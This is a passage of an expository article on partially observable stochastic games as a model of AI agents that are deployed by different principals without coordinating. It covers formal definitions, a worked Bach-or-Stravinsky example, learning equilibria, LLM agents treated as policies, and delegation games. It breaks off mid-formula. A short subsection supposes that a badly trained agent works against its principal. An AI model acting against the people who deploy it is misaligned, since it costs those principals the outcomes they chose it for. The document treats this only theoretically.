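# Partially observable stochastic games as a model of separately deployed AI agents

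## What is a partially observable stochastic game?

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act over time in a changing world, each seeing only part of it. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to plan for teams of robots and to study programs that learn alongside one another, and some call it a partially observable Markov game. Game theorists have had a closely related model, the game tree with hidden moves, since 1953. The players in a POSG may be rivals, partners or something in between, depending only on the rewards the modeller assigns them.

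### From one decision-maker to several

A single company fishing a lake faces a Markov decision process if it knows exactly how many fish the lake holds. The state is the stock of fish each year, the action is how much the company catches, and the reward is its profit on the catch. The remaining fish breed, and next year's stock depends partly on chance. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it looks, because the modeller can include in the state anything from the past that still matters.

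If the company has only a sonar reading, which may be wrong, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Old readings are now worth keeping, because five years of them give more information about the fish than the latest one alone.

If a second company fishes the lake, both catches affect next year's stock, so each company's future depends on what the other does. The model for this situation comes from Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version was limited to two players, one of whom won what the other lost, and to games with some chance of ending at every step. Kalogiannis (2021), in the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, shows that if the chance of stopping is never below q, and no single payoff is larger than M, then the expected total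 cannot exceed M + (1 − q)M + (1 − q)²M + … = M/q. Without the stopping chance, the total could grow without limit, and there would be no finite totals to compare. Later authors mostly use a discount factor γ instead, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A constant stopping chance q has the same effect on the sums as a discount factor of 1 − q.

Shapley's players see the state. A POSG drops that assumption: each company has its own sonar, and neither sees the other's catch.

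### The parts of the model

The definition that much of the literature cites comes from Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, who wanted an exact algorithm for such games. In the workshop version of that paper, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues write a POSG as a tuple, that is, an ordered list, ⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩:

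- I is a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n.
- S is a finite set of states.
- b₀ is the initial distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state.
- Aᵢ is the finite set of actions open to player i. One action for each player together make a joint action, a.
- Oᵢ is the finite set of observations that player i can receive. One for each player together make a joint observation, o.
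- P gives the transition and observation probabilities. P(s′, o | s, a) is the probability that joint action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ and produces joint observation o.
- Rᵢ is the reward function of player i, which assigns a number to each state and joint action.

P governs both how the state changes and what the players observe. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses two separate functions instead, one for the next state and one for the accompanying observations. In both versions the observations are joint, and their errors may be correlated. For example, a storm over the lake can spoil both sonar readings in the same year.

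### A small game written out in full

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game called Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose B or S, like two friends choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert without being able to phone each other. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Player 1 would rather meet at B and player 2 at S, but both would rather meet at either concert than not meet.

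Stastny and colleagues also have their agents play the game repeatedly. If we add a noisy signal through which each player sees the other's last move, the repeated game has every feature of a POSG and is still small enough to specify completely.

| Part of the model | In repeated Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |
|---|---|
| Players | 1 and 2 |
| States | start, BB, BS, SB, SS; after the start, the state is the last joint action, with player 1's move written first |
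| Initial distribution | probability 1 on "start" |
| Actions | B or S, for each player |
| Observations | "saw B" or "saw S", for each player, about the other's last move |
| Transitions | the next state is the joint action just played, with certainty |
| Observation probabilities | each signal is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the other player's signal |
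| Rewards | 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2 when both play B; 2 to each when both play S; otherwise 0 to each |

P is a table of 400 probabilities, one for each combination of five states, four joint actions, five next states and four joint observations. All but 80 of them are zero. The old state doesn't affect what happens next, so the table reduces to four short lists, one for each joint action. For example, if player 1 plays B and player 2 plays S, both signals are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, only player 1's is wrong with probability 0.09, only player 2's is wrong with probability 0.09, and both are wrong with probability 0.01.

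The example also assumes that the players do not see their rewards during play. Otherwise, a player that chose B would know from a reward of 4 that the other had also chosen B, and from a reward of 0 that it had not. The noisy signal would then add no information. We can suppose that the rewards accumulate in an account that someone else reads later.

### One step of play

At each step, the game is in some state and the players choose their actions simultaneously, each knowing only its own past actions and observations. The state and the joint action determine the rewards. The next state and the observations are then drawn at random with the probabilities in P, and each player receives only its own observation.

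Suppose that in the first step player 1 plays B and player 2 plays S, and that player 2's signal is wrong. Both earn 0 and the state becomes BS. Player 1's record is now "played B, saw S", which correctly indicates that they missed each other. Player 2's record is "played S, saw S", which wrongly indicates that they met. Neither player can see the other's record or the state.

A player's **history** is everything it has observed and done so far, in order. In this game the history is empty before the first move, and each step adds one action and one observation. The history does not include the state, though the observations may reveal something about it.

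A **policy** is a rule that gives, for every history a player could have, a probability for each of its actions. The probability that player i takes action a after history h is written πᵢ(a | h). Game theorists call this rule a behavioural strategy. "Always play B" is a policy that ignores the history. "Open with S, then play whatever the last signal showed" is another, and so is tossing a coin at every step. A policy has to cover even histories that look unlikely, because the noise may produce them. A **policy profile**, π, consists of one policy for each player. When Stastny and colleagues apply the model to artificial agents, they treat the policy as the agent itself, which a person or company chooses and deploys in the game.

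Once the profile is in place, only chance remains, and each player's rewards have a definite expected sum. The **value** of profile π to player i is

Vᵢ(π) = E[ Rᵢ(s⁰, a⁰) + γ Rᵢ(s¹, a¹) + γ² Rᵢ(s², a²) + … ],

where the superscripts on s and a count steps, and E stands for the average over everything random: the starting state, the transitions, the signals, and any coin-tossing inside the policies. The discount factor γ may be 0 or any positive number below 1. The list of values, one for each player, is the **payoff profile**. Stastny and colleagues define a value from the middle of the game in the same way, as the expected discounted rewards from a given history onward.

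Take γ = 0.8. If both players always play B, player 1 earns 4 at every step, for a value of 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20, and player 2 earns 1, for a value of 5, so the payoff profile is (20, 5). If both always play S, it is (10, 10), and if player 1 always plays B while player 2 always plays S, it is (0, 0). The signals don't affect these three profiles because the policies ignore them. Now suppose player 1 always plays B, while player 2 starts with S and then copies its last signal. Both players earn 0 in the first step. In each later step, player 2 has seen B with probability 0.9 and so plays B with that probability, which gives expected rewards of 3.6 for player 1 and 0.9 for player 2. Discounting and adding these rewards from the second step on gives a payoff profile of (14.4, 3.6).

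Some authors multiply the whole sum by 1 − γ, as Garrido-Merchán does for repeated games, so that a constant reward of 4 has the value 4 instead of 20. This changes only the scale. The games of Bernstein and colleagues last a finite number of steps, called the horizon, and the players add up their rewards without discounting.

### Special cases

Most of the older models are POSGs with part of the tuple restricted. A POSG with a single player is a POMDP, and if that player also sees the state, it is an ordinary Markov decision process.

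When several players all see the state, a partially observable stochastic game is a stochastic game like Shapley's, but with any number of players and any mix of interests. *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping* (2022) formalizes this condition by requiring that each player's observation set be the set of states and that its observation in state s be s itself.

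A partially observable stochastic game with a single state is a repeated game, in which the players face the same table of payoffs at every step. The modeller still has to specify what the players learn about each other's moves, which game theorists call monitoring. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes perfect monitoring, where everybody sees the full joint action, from imperfect public monitoring, where everybody sees the same noisy signal of it, and private monitoring, where each player gets its own signal. Bach or Stravinsky with noisy signals is a repeated game with private monitoring. It is written with five states, but they only store the last moves and don't affect rewards or later states. If the signals were always right, each player could work out the state from its own move and its signal, and the game would be fully observed. Players would learn nothing from signals that were right only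 half the time.

Garrido-Merchán points out that a repeated game with perfect monitoring also becomes exactly a stochastic game if we treat the entire list of past moves as the state. This is of little help in computation, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps.

When all players have the same reward function, the POSG is a common-payoff game. Planning researchers call it a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Garrido-Merchán's example has two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors, left or right with equal probability. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. They share a reward of 10 if both enter the victim's door, lose 10 if both enter the other one, and are penalised if they split up. Two signals for the left door would together make it 94 per cent likely that the victim is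 there, but each rescuer has only one signal and must act on it. The rescuers want the same thing, so their only difficulty is limited information. Bach or Stravinsky would become a common-payoff game if the players pooled their rewards and split them evenly. Each would then get 2.5 for meeting at B and 2 for meeting at S, so both would prefer to meet at B.

### Game trees and public information

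Game theorists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree. This representation, which Harold Kuhn set out in 1953, is called an extensive-form game. Each node is a point where a player or chance moves, each branch is a move, and the payoffs are at the ends. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must behave the same way at every node in it.

Bernstein and colleagues describe a POSG with a finite horizon as a type of extensive-form game with imperfect information. The two are so closely related that *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) credits the POSG to Kuhn. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019), Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues treat the POSG as the underlying description and derive the extensive-form game tree from it by "unrolling". First they put simultaneous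 moves in sequence, without letting the later player learn what the earlier one did. Then they add a chance move for the transition and the observations, and they give every possible course of play its own node, even where two courses lead to the same state.

In the noisy Bach or Stravinsky game, one step has 16 possible courses of play, because there are four joint actions and four pairs of signals. Player 1 sees only its own move and its own signal, so it can sort these courses into only four groups, and each of its information sets after one step contains four nodes. After three steps there are 4,096 courses of play, while the POSG still has five states. The tree is larger, but many algorithms for games such as poker require the game in that form.

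The derivation also works in reverse if the players never forget what they once knew and can keep track of time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that any tree meeting both conditions comes from some POSG, and they add that every game played against people in the real world meets them.

Converting the game to a classical tree does lose some information, however. Kuhn's information sets describe what a player knows only when it is that player's turn. Kovařík and Lisý (2019), in *Problems with the EFG formalism*, compare this, taken literally, to a player who enters the room for each turn, hears from a referee what has happened, moves, and leaves again. The tree doesn't record when a piece of news arrived or who else was there to hear it. This information can't always be reconstructed afterwards, since Kovařík and colleagues give two games that have the same classical tree but differ in what the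 waiting player knows.

They address this with a small change to the POSG, called a factored-observation stochastic game. Each observation has a private part, which goes to one player, and a public part, such as a card turned face up, which goes to all players in a way that makes it clear to everyone that all have received it. Everyone can have a piece of information without it being public. In their example, a traveller is at an airport, and a friend would gladly pick the traveller up. The friend knows that the traveller would like this, but if the two have never discussed it, the traveller should take a taxi.

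The split doesn't change what players know, what they can do or what payoffs they receive, and merging the two parts again gives an ordinary POSG. It helps with computation because all players can condition on the public record and know that the others can too, so each can reason only about the situations that fit that record. A large game then breaks into smaller pieces, and Kovařík and colleagues trace several advances in poker and the card game Hanabi to this kind of decomposition.

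In the noisy Bach or Stravinsky game, the public part is empty. Suppose a display visible to both players replaced the private signals and showed each player's last move correctly with probability 0.9. Neither player would see the other's move more accurately. But player 1 knows its own move, so it would notice whenever the display misreported that move and would know that player 2 had been misled. Player 1 cannot tell this when the signals are private.

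### Where definitions differ

Kovařík and colleagues remark that the many published versions of the POSG all behave similarly. The differences still matter to anyone writing down a particular game, especially differences in what an observation may depend on. Bernstein and colleagues allow it to depend on the old state, the new state and the joint action. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it depends on the new state and the joint action, and the environment determines whether it includes anything about the other players' moves. In *PettingZoo* (2020), which presents a software library for multi-agent learning, an observation depends on the state and the player's own action. Stastny and colleagues have it depend on the state alone.

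Under that last convention, a player can see another's action only if the state records it, which is why the table above has five states. Under the convention of Bernstein and colleagues, one state would be enough, since the signals could depend directly on the joint action. Kovařík and colleagues use observations without noise, and note that one can imitate noise by hiding an extra variable in the state. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, this variable would determine whether each of the two signals will be wrong. Each of the four joint actions would then need four states, making 17 with the start state.

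Authors also disagree about rewards. In *PettingZoo* a reward may depend on the next state as well as the present one, and in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* it may be random. These choices usually matter less than whether a player sees its reward. Some authors include rewards in the history by default. In Kovařík and colleagues' model, a player learns its reward only if the observation reveals it, and they give the example of a thief who takes a wallet without looking inside. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky with private monitoring, including rewards in the history lets each player work out the other's last move without error, so the monitoring becomes perfect.

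## How does the game describe principals who deploy trained agents?

In many games, a **principal** chooses and deploys an agent to make the moves, and the principal receives the payoff. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gives examples built on large language models (LLMs), such as a procurement agent that negotiates a company's supply contracts and a personal finance agent with access to someone's bank account. The principals in these examples are the company and the account holder.

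Stastny and colleagues use the POSG to describe principals who train their agents offline, before the agents have interacted, and then deploy them without coordinating. For example, two companies might each train a negotiating agent this way. The agents take the actions and receive the observations, but the reward functions belong to the principals.

### One choice, then many moves

Each principal makes one decision, which policy to deploy. The principals may decide on different dates, but their choices are simultaneous in the game-theoretic sense because neither knows the other's choice when making its own. The policies then play the POSG, and the principals only collect the rewards. So there are two games, the principals' single choice of policies and the long interaction between those policies. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an essay on avoiding conflict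 between the systems of different AI developers, treats the deployed agents as moves in the first game.

We can write the first game as a table for repeated Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with noisy signals, a discount factor of 0.8, and three policies: always play B, always play S, and "copy", which starts with S and then plays the action the last signal showed. Principal 1 chooses the row and principal 2 chooses the column. Each cell lists principal 1's value first, then principal 2's.

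| | Always B | Always S | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always B** | 20, 5 | 0, 0 | 14.4, 3.6 |
| **Always S** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 9.2, 9.2 |
| **Copy** | 14.4, 3.6 | 9.2, 9.2 | 7.8, 6.7 |

Each cell summarizes infinitely repeated play in two numbers. When both agents copy, they start out meeting at S, but one wrong signal can separate them, and in the long run they meet only half the time. Both principals therefore do worse than if both agents always played S.

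The full table has a row for every policy. A player's first three moves can follow 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories, and choosing B or S for each gives 2²¹ rules, about two million, without counting rules that toss coins or cover a fourth move. Game theorists call this way of writing a game the strategic form. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) explain in *Efficient learning equilibrium* that an "action" in this form stands for a complete policy, covering every situation that could arise.

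In the first game, principals cannot revise their choice of policy after deployment. If principal 1 deploys "always B" and principal 2 deploys "always S", the agents fail to coordinate at every step and both principals earn nothing. Two people in this position would soon try something else, but an agent in the model does so only if its policy already provides for it.

### Two kinds of ignorance

The agents do not see the whole state, and the principals do not see each other's policies. Different parts of the mathematics represent these two limits.

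The POSG itself models the agents' ignorance. The policy πᵢ takes only player i's own history as input, and the probabilities in P determine how much that history reveals about the state.

The principals' ignorance appears nowhere in the tuple. It belongs to the table, where principal 1 has to pick one row without knowing the column. If it has some idea of what the other might deploy, it can give each possible policy π₂ a probability μ(π₂) and choose the π₁ that maximises

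Σ μ(π₂) V₁(π₁, π₂),

where the sum runs over the policies it thinks possible. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, set their LLM agents a problem of this form. They draw each opponent's policy from a set of fixed, rule-based and adaptive strategies, and look for the policy with the highest expected total reward over that draw.

Suppose principal 1 thinks there is a probability p that the other agent always plays B, and that otherwise it always plays S. Principal 1 does not know which at deployment, but a copying agent finds out during play. "Always B" is worth 20p, "always S" is worth 10(1 − p), and "copy" is worth 14.4p + 9.2(1 − p). Copying is best when p is between about 0.05 and 0.62. At p = 0.5 it is worth 11.8, compared with 10 for "always B" and 5 for "always S".

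Ignorance of the state and ignorance of the other agent's policy can occur separately. Clifton and Riché's *Towards cooperation in learning games* studies stochastic games in which both agents see the state and each other's actions and rewards, but neither sees the other's policy. The two rescuers in the earlier example could agree on both policies in advance and still not know which door hides the victim.

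A modeller can also put a fact about the other agent into the hidden state. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* does this with the other players' learning rules. If those rules stay fixed, they become part of one agent's environment, and that agent faces a single-agent partially observable decision problem. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), the hidden facts are the other agents' capabilities, which an agent can discover only by choosing to interact with them. In both cases, the principal has to supply an assumption about what the other agents might be like for the calculation.

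### Agents that go on learning

The copying agent reacts to signals, but nobody retrains it. Many other systems continue to learn after deployment, and Clifton and Riché model this by distinguishing a base game from a learning game. The base game has the usual states, actions and rewards. In the learning game, each principal submits a **learning algorithm** σᵢ, a fixed rule that turns each history h into policy parameters θᵢ, such as the weights of a neural network, so the parameters change as the history grows.

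To see what such an agent does, we can put the two steps together. After history h, the algorithm produces the parameters σᵢ(h), and the policy with those parameters gives each action a probability:

πᵢ(a | h) = probability of a under the parameters σᵢ(h), given the current state.

In Clifton and Riché's setting, the current state is the last entry in the history h, so the right-hand side depends only on h. The whole arrangement therefore maps histories to action probabilities, which makes it a policy by definition. Brafman and Tennenholtz likewise call a learning algorithm "an instance of a policy".

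For example, an agent in Bach or Stravinsky might have one parameter θ, its probability of playing B, and set it to (1 + the number of B signals so far) / (2 + the total number of signals). θ starts at 0.5 and is 0.6 after two B signals and one S signal. An observer would see the agent learning about its partner, but in the POSG the agent is a fixed rule that assigns probability 0.6 to B after every history with those counts. The rule can use only what the history contains, so an agent that learns from rewards has to observe them. If its updates involve random numbers, we can count these among its observations.

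The separate description is still useful because the choice of algorithm raises its own questions. Brafman and Tennenholtz treat this choice as a move in a game against other agent designers, and they criticise earlier researchers for asking only whether learners converge to an equilibrium. (A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile in which no principal gains by changing only its own policy.) Two learners may converge to an equilibrium of the base game even though one designer would have earned more by submitting a different learner. In a **learning equilibrium**, the algorithms themselves form a Nash equilibrium, so no designer gains by changing only its own algorithm.

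Clifton and Riché define equilibrium for one base game and a given set of algorithms for each principal, and require that no principal can do better with another algorithm from its set. Brafman and Tennenholtz require that neither designer can gain by switching algorithms, whatever the payoff table turns out to be. Their agents start without knowing the table, and the designers assume no probabilities over the possible tables.

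Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that this strict requirement can be met in repeated games where both agents see all actions and payoffs. If each agent has k actions, the agents first play all k² joint actions once, so both see the entire payoff table. In Bach or Stravinsky, this takes four steps. They then compute a Nash equilibrium and play it from then on. If one agent refuses to explore, the other holds it to the payoff it could have guaranteed itself. The agents reach their equilibrium payoffs, or come close, after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with k.

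When the table has several equilibria, the construction requires both agents to pick one using the same ordering, fixed in advance. Principals who do not coordinate may give their agents different orderings. If one designer's list puts B first and the other's puts S first, the agents will explore together perfectly, but afterwards one will always play B and the other S.

Payoffs in both papers are long-run averages, so a finite period of learning does not affect them. With a discount factor of 0.8, however, the first ten steps carry 89 per cent of the total weight, so an agent that took ten steps to learn would have little left to gain. Clifton and Riché's algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, must also infer from the other agent's actions whether that agent is learning cooperatively.

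### Language models as policies

An LLM agent also fits the definition of a policy. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) divides such an agent into three parts. A serialiser turns the history into text, for example a set of instructions followed by a transcript of past actions and observations. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of that text. A parser then extracts an action from the continuation. The probability πᵢ(a | h) is the chance that the model, given the text for h, writes a continuation that the parser reads as action a.

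Everything that affects this probability belongs to the policy. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model's parameters as the policy, while *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) labels policies by their prompts. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that the policy must include both the parameters and the prompt. Its agents retrieve written rules into the prompt, and their weights determine how they interpret those rules, so a change to either can change what an agent does. Two companies that rent the same model and give it different instructions have therefore deployed different policies.

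A tool that only helps the agent choose, such as a calculator, is part of its policy, whereas a web search that returns new information about the game is an action followed by an observation.

An LLM agent's context, the text it is given, plays the role of the history. The agent can also learn by adapting to this text, without any change to its weights. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which process a history much as an LLM processes text, against randomly drawn opponents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With their weights fixed, the trained agents could identify a new opponent and move towards the best response within a single episode. In the terms of the learning game, the learning algorithm is part of the trained network.

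The correspondence is not exact, however, because a long history may not fit into the context. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that the agent then works from a shortened version or a summary. *SIRI* (2026) adds that the context generally lacks some of the information about the hidden state needed for the best decision. An agent with an incomplete history still has a policy, but it behaves the same way after histories that look the same in its context, so its principal can't deploy every policy in the table.

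Wording is harder for a POSG to handle, because the game doesn't represent the names of actions and renaming them changes no payoff. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether renaming changes how agents behave. In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can give up some reward to show Bob the animal, send a signal with a light bulb at no penalty, or end the game for a small reward. The researchers prompted each model 100 times from the same position to estimate its action probabilities, then renamed the signals from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light". The GPT models became more likely to show the animal. Qwen3-14B became more likely to end the game, and more likely still when the researchers translated the whole description into German.

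*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) points out that Hayler and colleagues used an older generation of models, such as GPT-5.2, so later models may not shift in the same way. The mathematical difficulty doesn't depend on the size of the shift. To keep the policy well defined, we have to include the wording in the serialiser or the observations. A principal controls its own prompt, but not the language of a website its agent visits.

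The experiment also shows that a principal may know little about its own policy. With a hundred samples, a principal can estimate a probability near one half only to within about ten percentage points either way, and only for one history. Hayler and colleagues distinguish such "text agents", which the researchers prompt for every move, from "code agents", which write a program for the whole game in advance. The program is literally a policy, and its principal can read it before deployment.

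Chattopadhayay and Halder also mention that some outputs contain no readable action, so the surrounding software has to retry or fall back on a default, which makes that software part of the policy too. They add that commercial services may return different answers to the same prompt even when the user has set the randomness to zero. This variation is harmless as long as the probabilities stay the same. But if the provider replaces the model during the game, the agent's behaviour changes for a reason that isn't in its history. The modeller then has to put the model version into the state or add the provider as another player.

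### When the agent has goals of its own

Each player in the POSG has one reward function, which is the principal's. The agent's internal goals, if it has any, do not appear. If a badly trained agent works against its principal, the mathematics still holds, and the agent is a policy with a low value. But this case breaks the assumption that the principal can choose any policy in the table.

Sometimes a principal will even want its agent to pursue a goal that differs from the principal's own. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), each user has a fixed learning agent and controls only the preferences they declare to it. The agents then play a repeated game, which creates a second game among the users over what to declare. Honest declarations need not be an equilibrium of that second game. In Bach or Stravinsky, principal 2 might tell its agent that meeting at B is worth nothing.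 The agent would then keep choosing S, and if the other agent came to choose S too, principal 2 would earn 2 per step instead of 1.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) represents both sets of goals explicitly. A delegation game has one payoff table for the agents and another for the principals, with the same actions in both. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, which gives a car a payoff of 6, and a beachfront road, which gives 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road.

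A control failure occurs when a car takes the motorway although its passenger would prefer the beach. A cooperation failure can occur even if each car's payoffs match its passenger's preferences exactly. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other also takes the motorway and 6 rather than 0 if it doesn't. Both therefore take the motorway and average 3, although they would average 4 if one of them took the beach instead.

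Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment and capability, which gives four measures:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. They bring both sets of payoffs to a common centre and scale, measure the distance between them, and subtract half of it from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. If a passenger valued the beachfront at 6 and the motorway at 2, with the same congestion costs, the car would score about 0.16.
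- **Individual capability** is the share of the attainable payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do. If the other car is on the motorway, our car can get 2 or 3. Tossing a coin yields 2.5 on average and scores 0.5.
- **Collective alignment** is higher the closer each agent's preferences are to those of the group as a whole, and reaches 1 when all agents rank the outcomes identically.
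- **Collective capability** measures how far the agents rise above their worst equilibrium. For perfectly capable cars, an average of 3 scores 0, an average of 4 scores 1, and 3.5 scores 0.5.

Three of these measures appear in a bound on the principals' loss, which is the gap between the best average payoff they could have had and the one they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R.

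The first term is the loss from misaligned agents. IAᵢ is individual alignment, n is the number of principals, and m̂ᵢ measures how much the outcome matters to principal i. The first difference in the square brackets is the loss from individual mistakes, where w₀ is the agents' average payoff in their worst equilibrium and w_ε is the worst they can get given their actual capabilities. The rest of the bracket is the loss from failing to cooperate, where CC is collective capability and w⋆ is the best average the agents could reach. K and r* are scaling constants. R corrects for agents whose payoffs have a different scale from their principals', and it disappears if the scales match. The fourth measure, collective alignment, limits how far the best available outcome can fall short of giving every principal its favourite.

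Control alone guarantees very little. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some two-player games, the principals lose almost everything they could lose in the only equilibrium, even though both agents share their principals' preferences exactly and respond perfectly to each other.

To test the bounds, the researchers generated 25 random games for each setting, each with about ten outcomes, and varied one measure while holding the other three at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, though the bounds became looser. For each setting, the researchers selected outcomes that fitted the chosen capabilities instead of using trained agents, so the results illustrate the theorem but tell us little about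 how real systems score.

Scoring real systems would be difficult. In a second experiment, Sourbut and colleagues estimated the four measures from samples of play and found alignment much easier to infer than capability. Capability is harder because an observer judging whether an agent could have done better needs to see outcomes that a consistent agent may never produce. The framework also assumes that each principal has one agent and takes no actions directly.

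### When rewards are private

In the simplest reading of the model, both principals know the entire tuple, including each other's rewards. Stastny and colleagues assume this in their experiments because their algorithms require it. In practice, a company rarely knows what a deal is worth to the other side.

Game theorists handle this with private types. A player's **type** is whatever it alone knows about itself, such as its payoffs. We can store the type in the initial state, and the game is still an ordinary POSG. Suppose that meeting at B is worth either 1 or 3 to player 2, with equal probability. We make two versions of every state, one for each type, and b₀ assigns probability 0.5 to each version of the start state. We then add an opening step in which the actions have no effect and player 2 observes its type. The type never changes, and player 2's reward depends on it.

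Player 2's policy now has to specify what its agent does as each type, although principal 2 already knows its own type. The part for the other type goes unused, but it matters to principal 1, which must consider what both types would deploy.

The construction gives both principals the same probabilities over types. Brafman and Tennenholtz object that machine learning usually assumes no such distribution, and it is partly for this reason that their learning equilibrium does without one. The price becomes clear when agents see each other's actions but not each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in the conference version of *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, show that in this case an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. Their proof uses two games:

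| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first, first | 6, 0 | 6, 9 |
| first, second | 0, 100 | 0, 1 |
| second, first | 5, −100 | 5, 11 |
| second, second | 1, 500 | 1, 10 |

Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't tell them apart. The only equilibrium of game 1 is for both to play their second action, and the only equilibrium of game 2 is for both to play their first. But in game 2, player 2 can act as if they were playing game 1. Player 1 then switches to its second action, which raises player 2's payoff from 9 to 10 and lowers player 1's from 6 to 1. No pair of algorithms can reach the right equilibrium in both games and also remove player 2's incentive to do this.

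A shared prior does not remove the better-informed side's advantage either. In *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024), nature draws a game from a known distribution, each player receives a private signal about it, and the two play it repeatedly. The players choose learning algorithms, as in Clifton and Riché's learning game. The benchmark is a player's Stackelberg value, the payoff it could secure by committing to a strategy before the other responds.

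If player 1 knows the game exactly, some equilibrium always gives it this value. When player 2 is less informed, there are distributions for which no equilibrium gives player 2 its own full value. Player 2 may eventually learn which game it is in, but if its algorithm used that knowledge to get its full value, player 1 would have done better to deploy an algorithm that kept player 2 from learning. When neither player knows the game exactly, the one with the poorer signal sometimes does better than the other, because the structure of the games may let it learn faster.

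### When the principals have different models

Both principals also need the same correct model of the environment to fill in the table with the same numbers. Suppose principal 1 believes that the signals in Bach or Stravinsky are right 90 per cent of the time, when they are right only half the time. It also thinks the other agent is equally likely to always play B or always play S. It calculates that copying is worth 11.8, so it deploys the copying agent. Copying is actually worth 7, and "always B" would have earned 10.

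Data may not correct such errors. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses cases in which an agent cannot tell which of several models of another agent is correct, for example whether the other agent is bluffing or will carry out its threat.

Small errors can also lead to bad outcomes. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) describes two agents playing a version of Chicken, in which each can yield or push ahead and the worst outcome is for both to push ahead. The agents estimate the payoffs slightly differently, and each plays its part in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff by its own estimate. A tiny difference in the estimates can change which equilibrium that is. The agents' errors are independent and equally likely to favour either side, so a quarter of the time each agent expects the other to yield, and both push ahead.

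Clifton's remedy is for the agents to agree on a common model before they act. Each reports its estimated payoffs. If the reports are close enough, the agents average them and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game. Otherwise, they fall back on their original policies. The cutoff discourages an agent from exaggerating in its own favour, but it also means honest agents will sometimes fail to agree.

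Clifton models the principals' choice of reporting policies as a game in which each agent's model of the world is private information. The agents therefore don't need to share a model, but the principals have to agree on the distribution of environments in which they train their agents. Clifton also assumes that the agents will face the same distribution after deployment, but calls this assumption "extremely unrealistic".

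## Why do policies depend on the whole history?

Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land at step 1, sees nothing at steps 2 and 3, and at step 3 has to name the side that came up. It earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. A policy that uses only the current observation gets the same blank observation at step 3 whichever side came up. If it answers "heads" with probability p, it earns 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 on average. A policy that also uses the observation from step 1 can name the correct side every time and earn 1.

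This is why a policy takes the whole history as its input. But the history gets longer at every step, so we would like to replace it with something smaller, which is always possible for a single agent.

### When a belief is enough

A player's **belief** is the set of probabilities it assigns to what it cannot see, given its history. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates this with the tiger game, a standard test problem. A tiger is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The player can instead listen, for a reward of −1, and it then hears a growl from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time.

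After one growl from the left, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. After two, it is 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. With one action remaining, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5 at the first belief and 6.7 at the second, so the agent should open it only after the second growl. The order of the growls doesn't matter. An agent that has heard left, right, left, left also has a belief of 0.97, because the growl from the right cancels one from the left. It should therefore act the same way as the agent that has heard two growls from the left.

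In general, if the agent has belief b, takes action a and then observes o, its new probability for state s′ is

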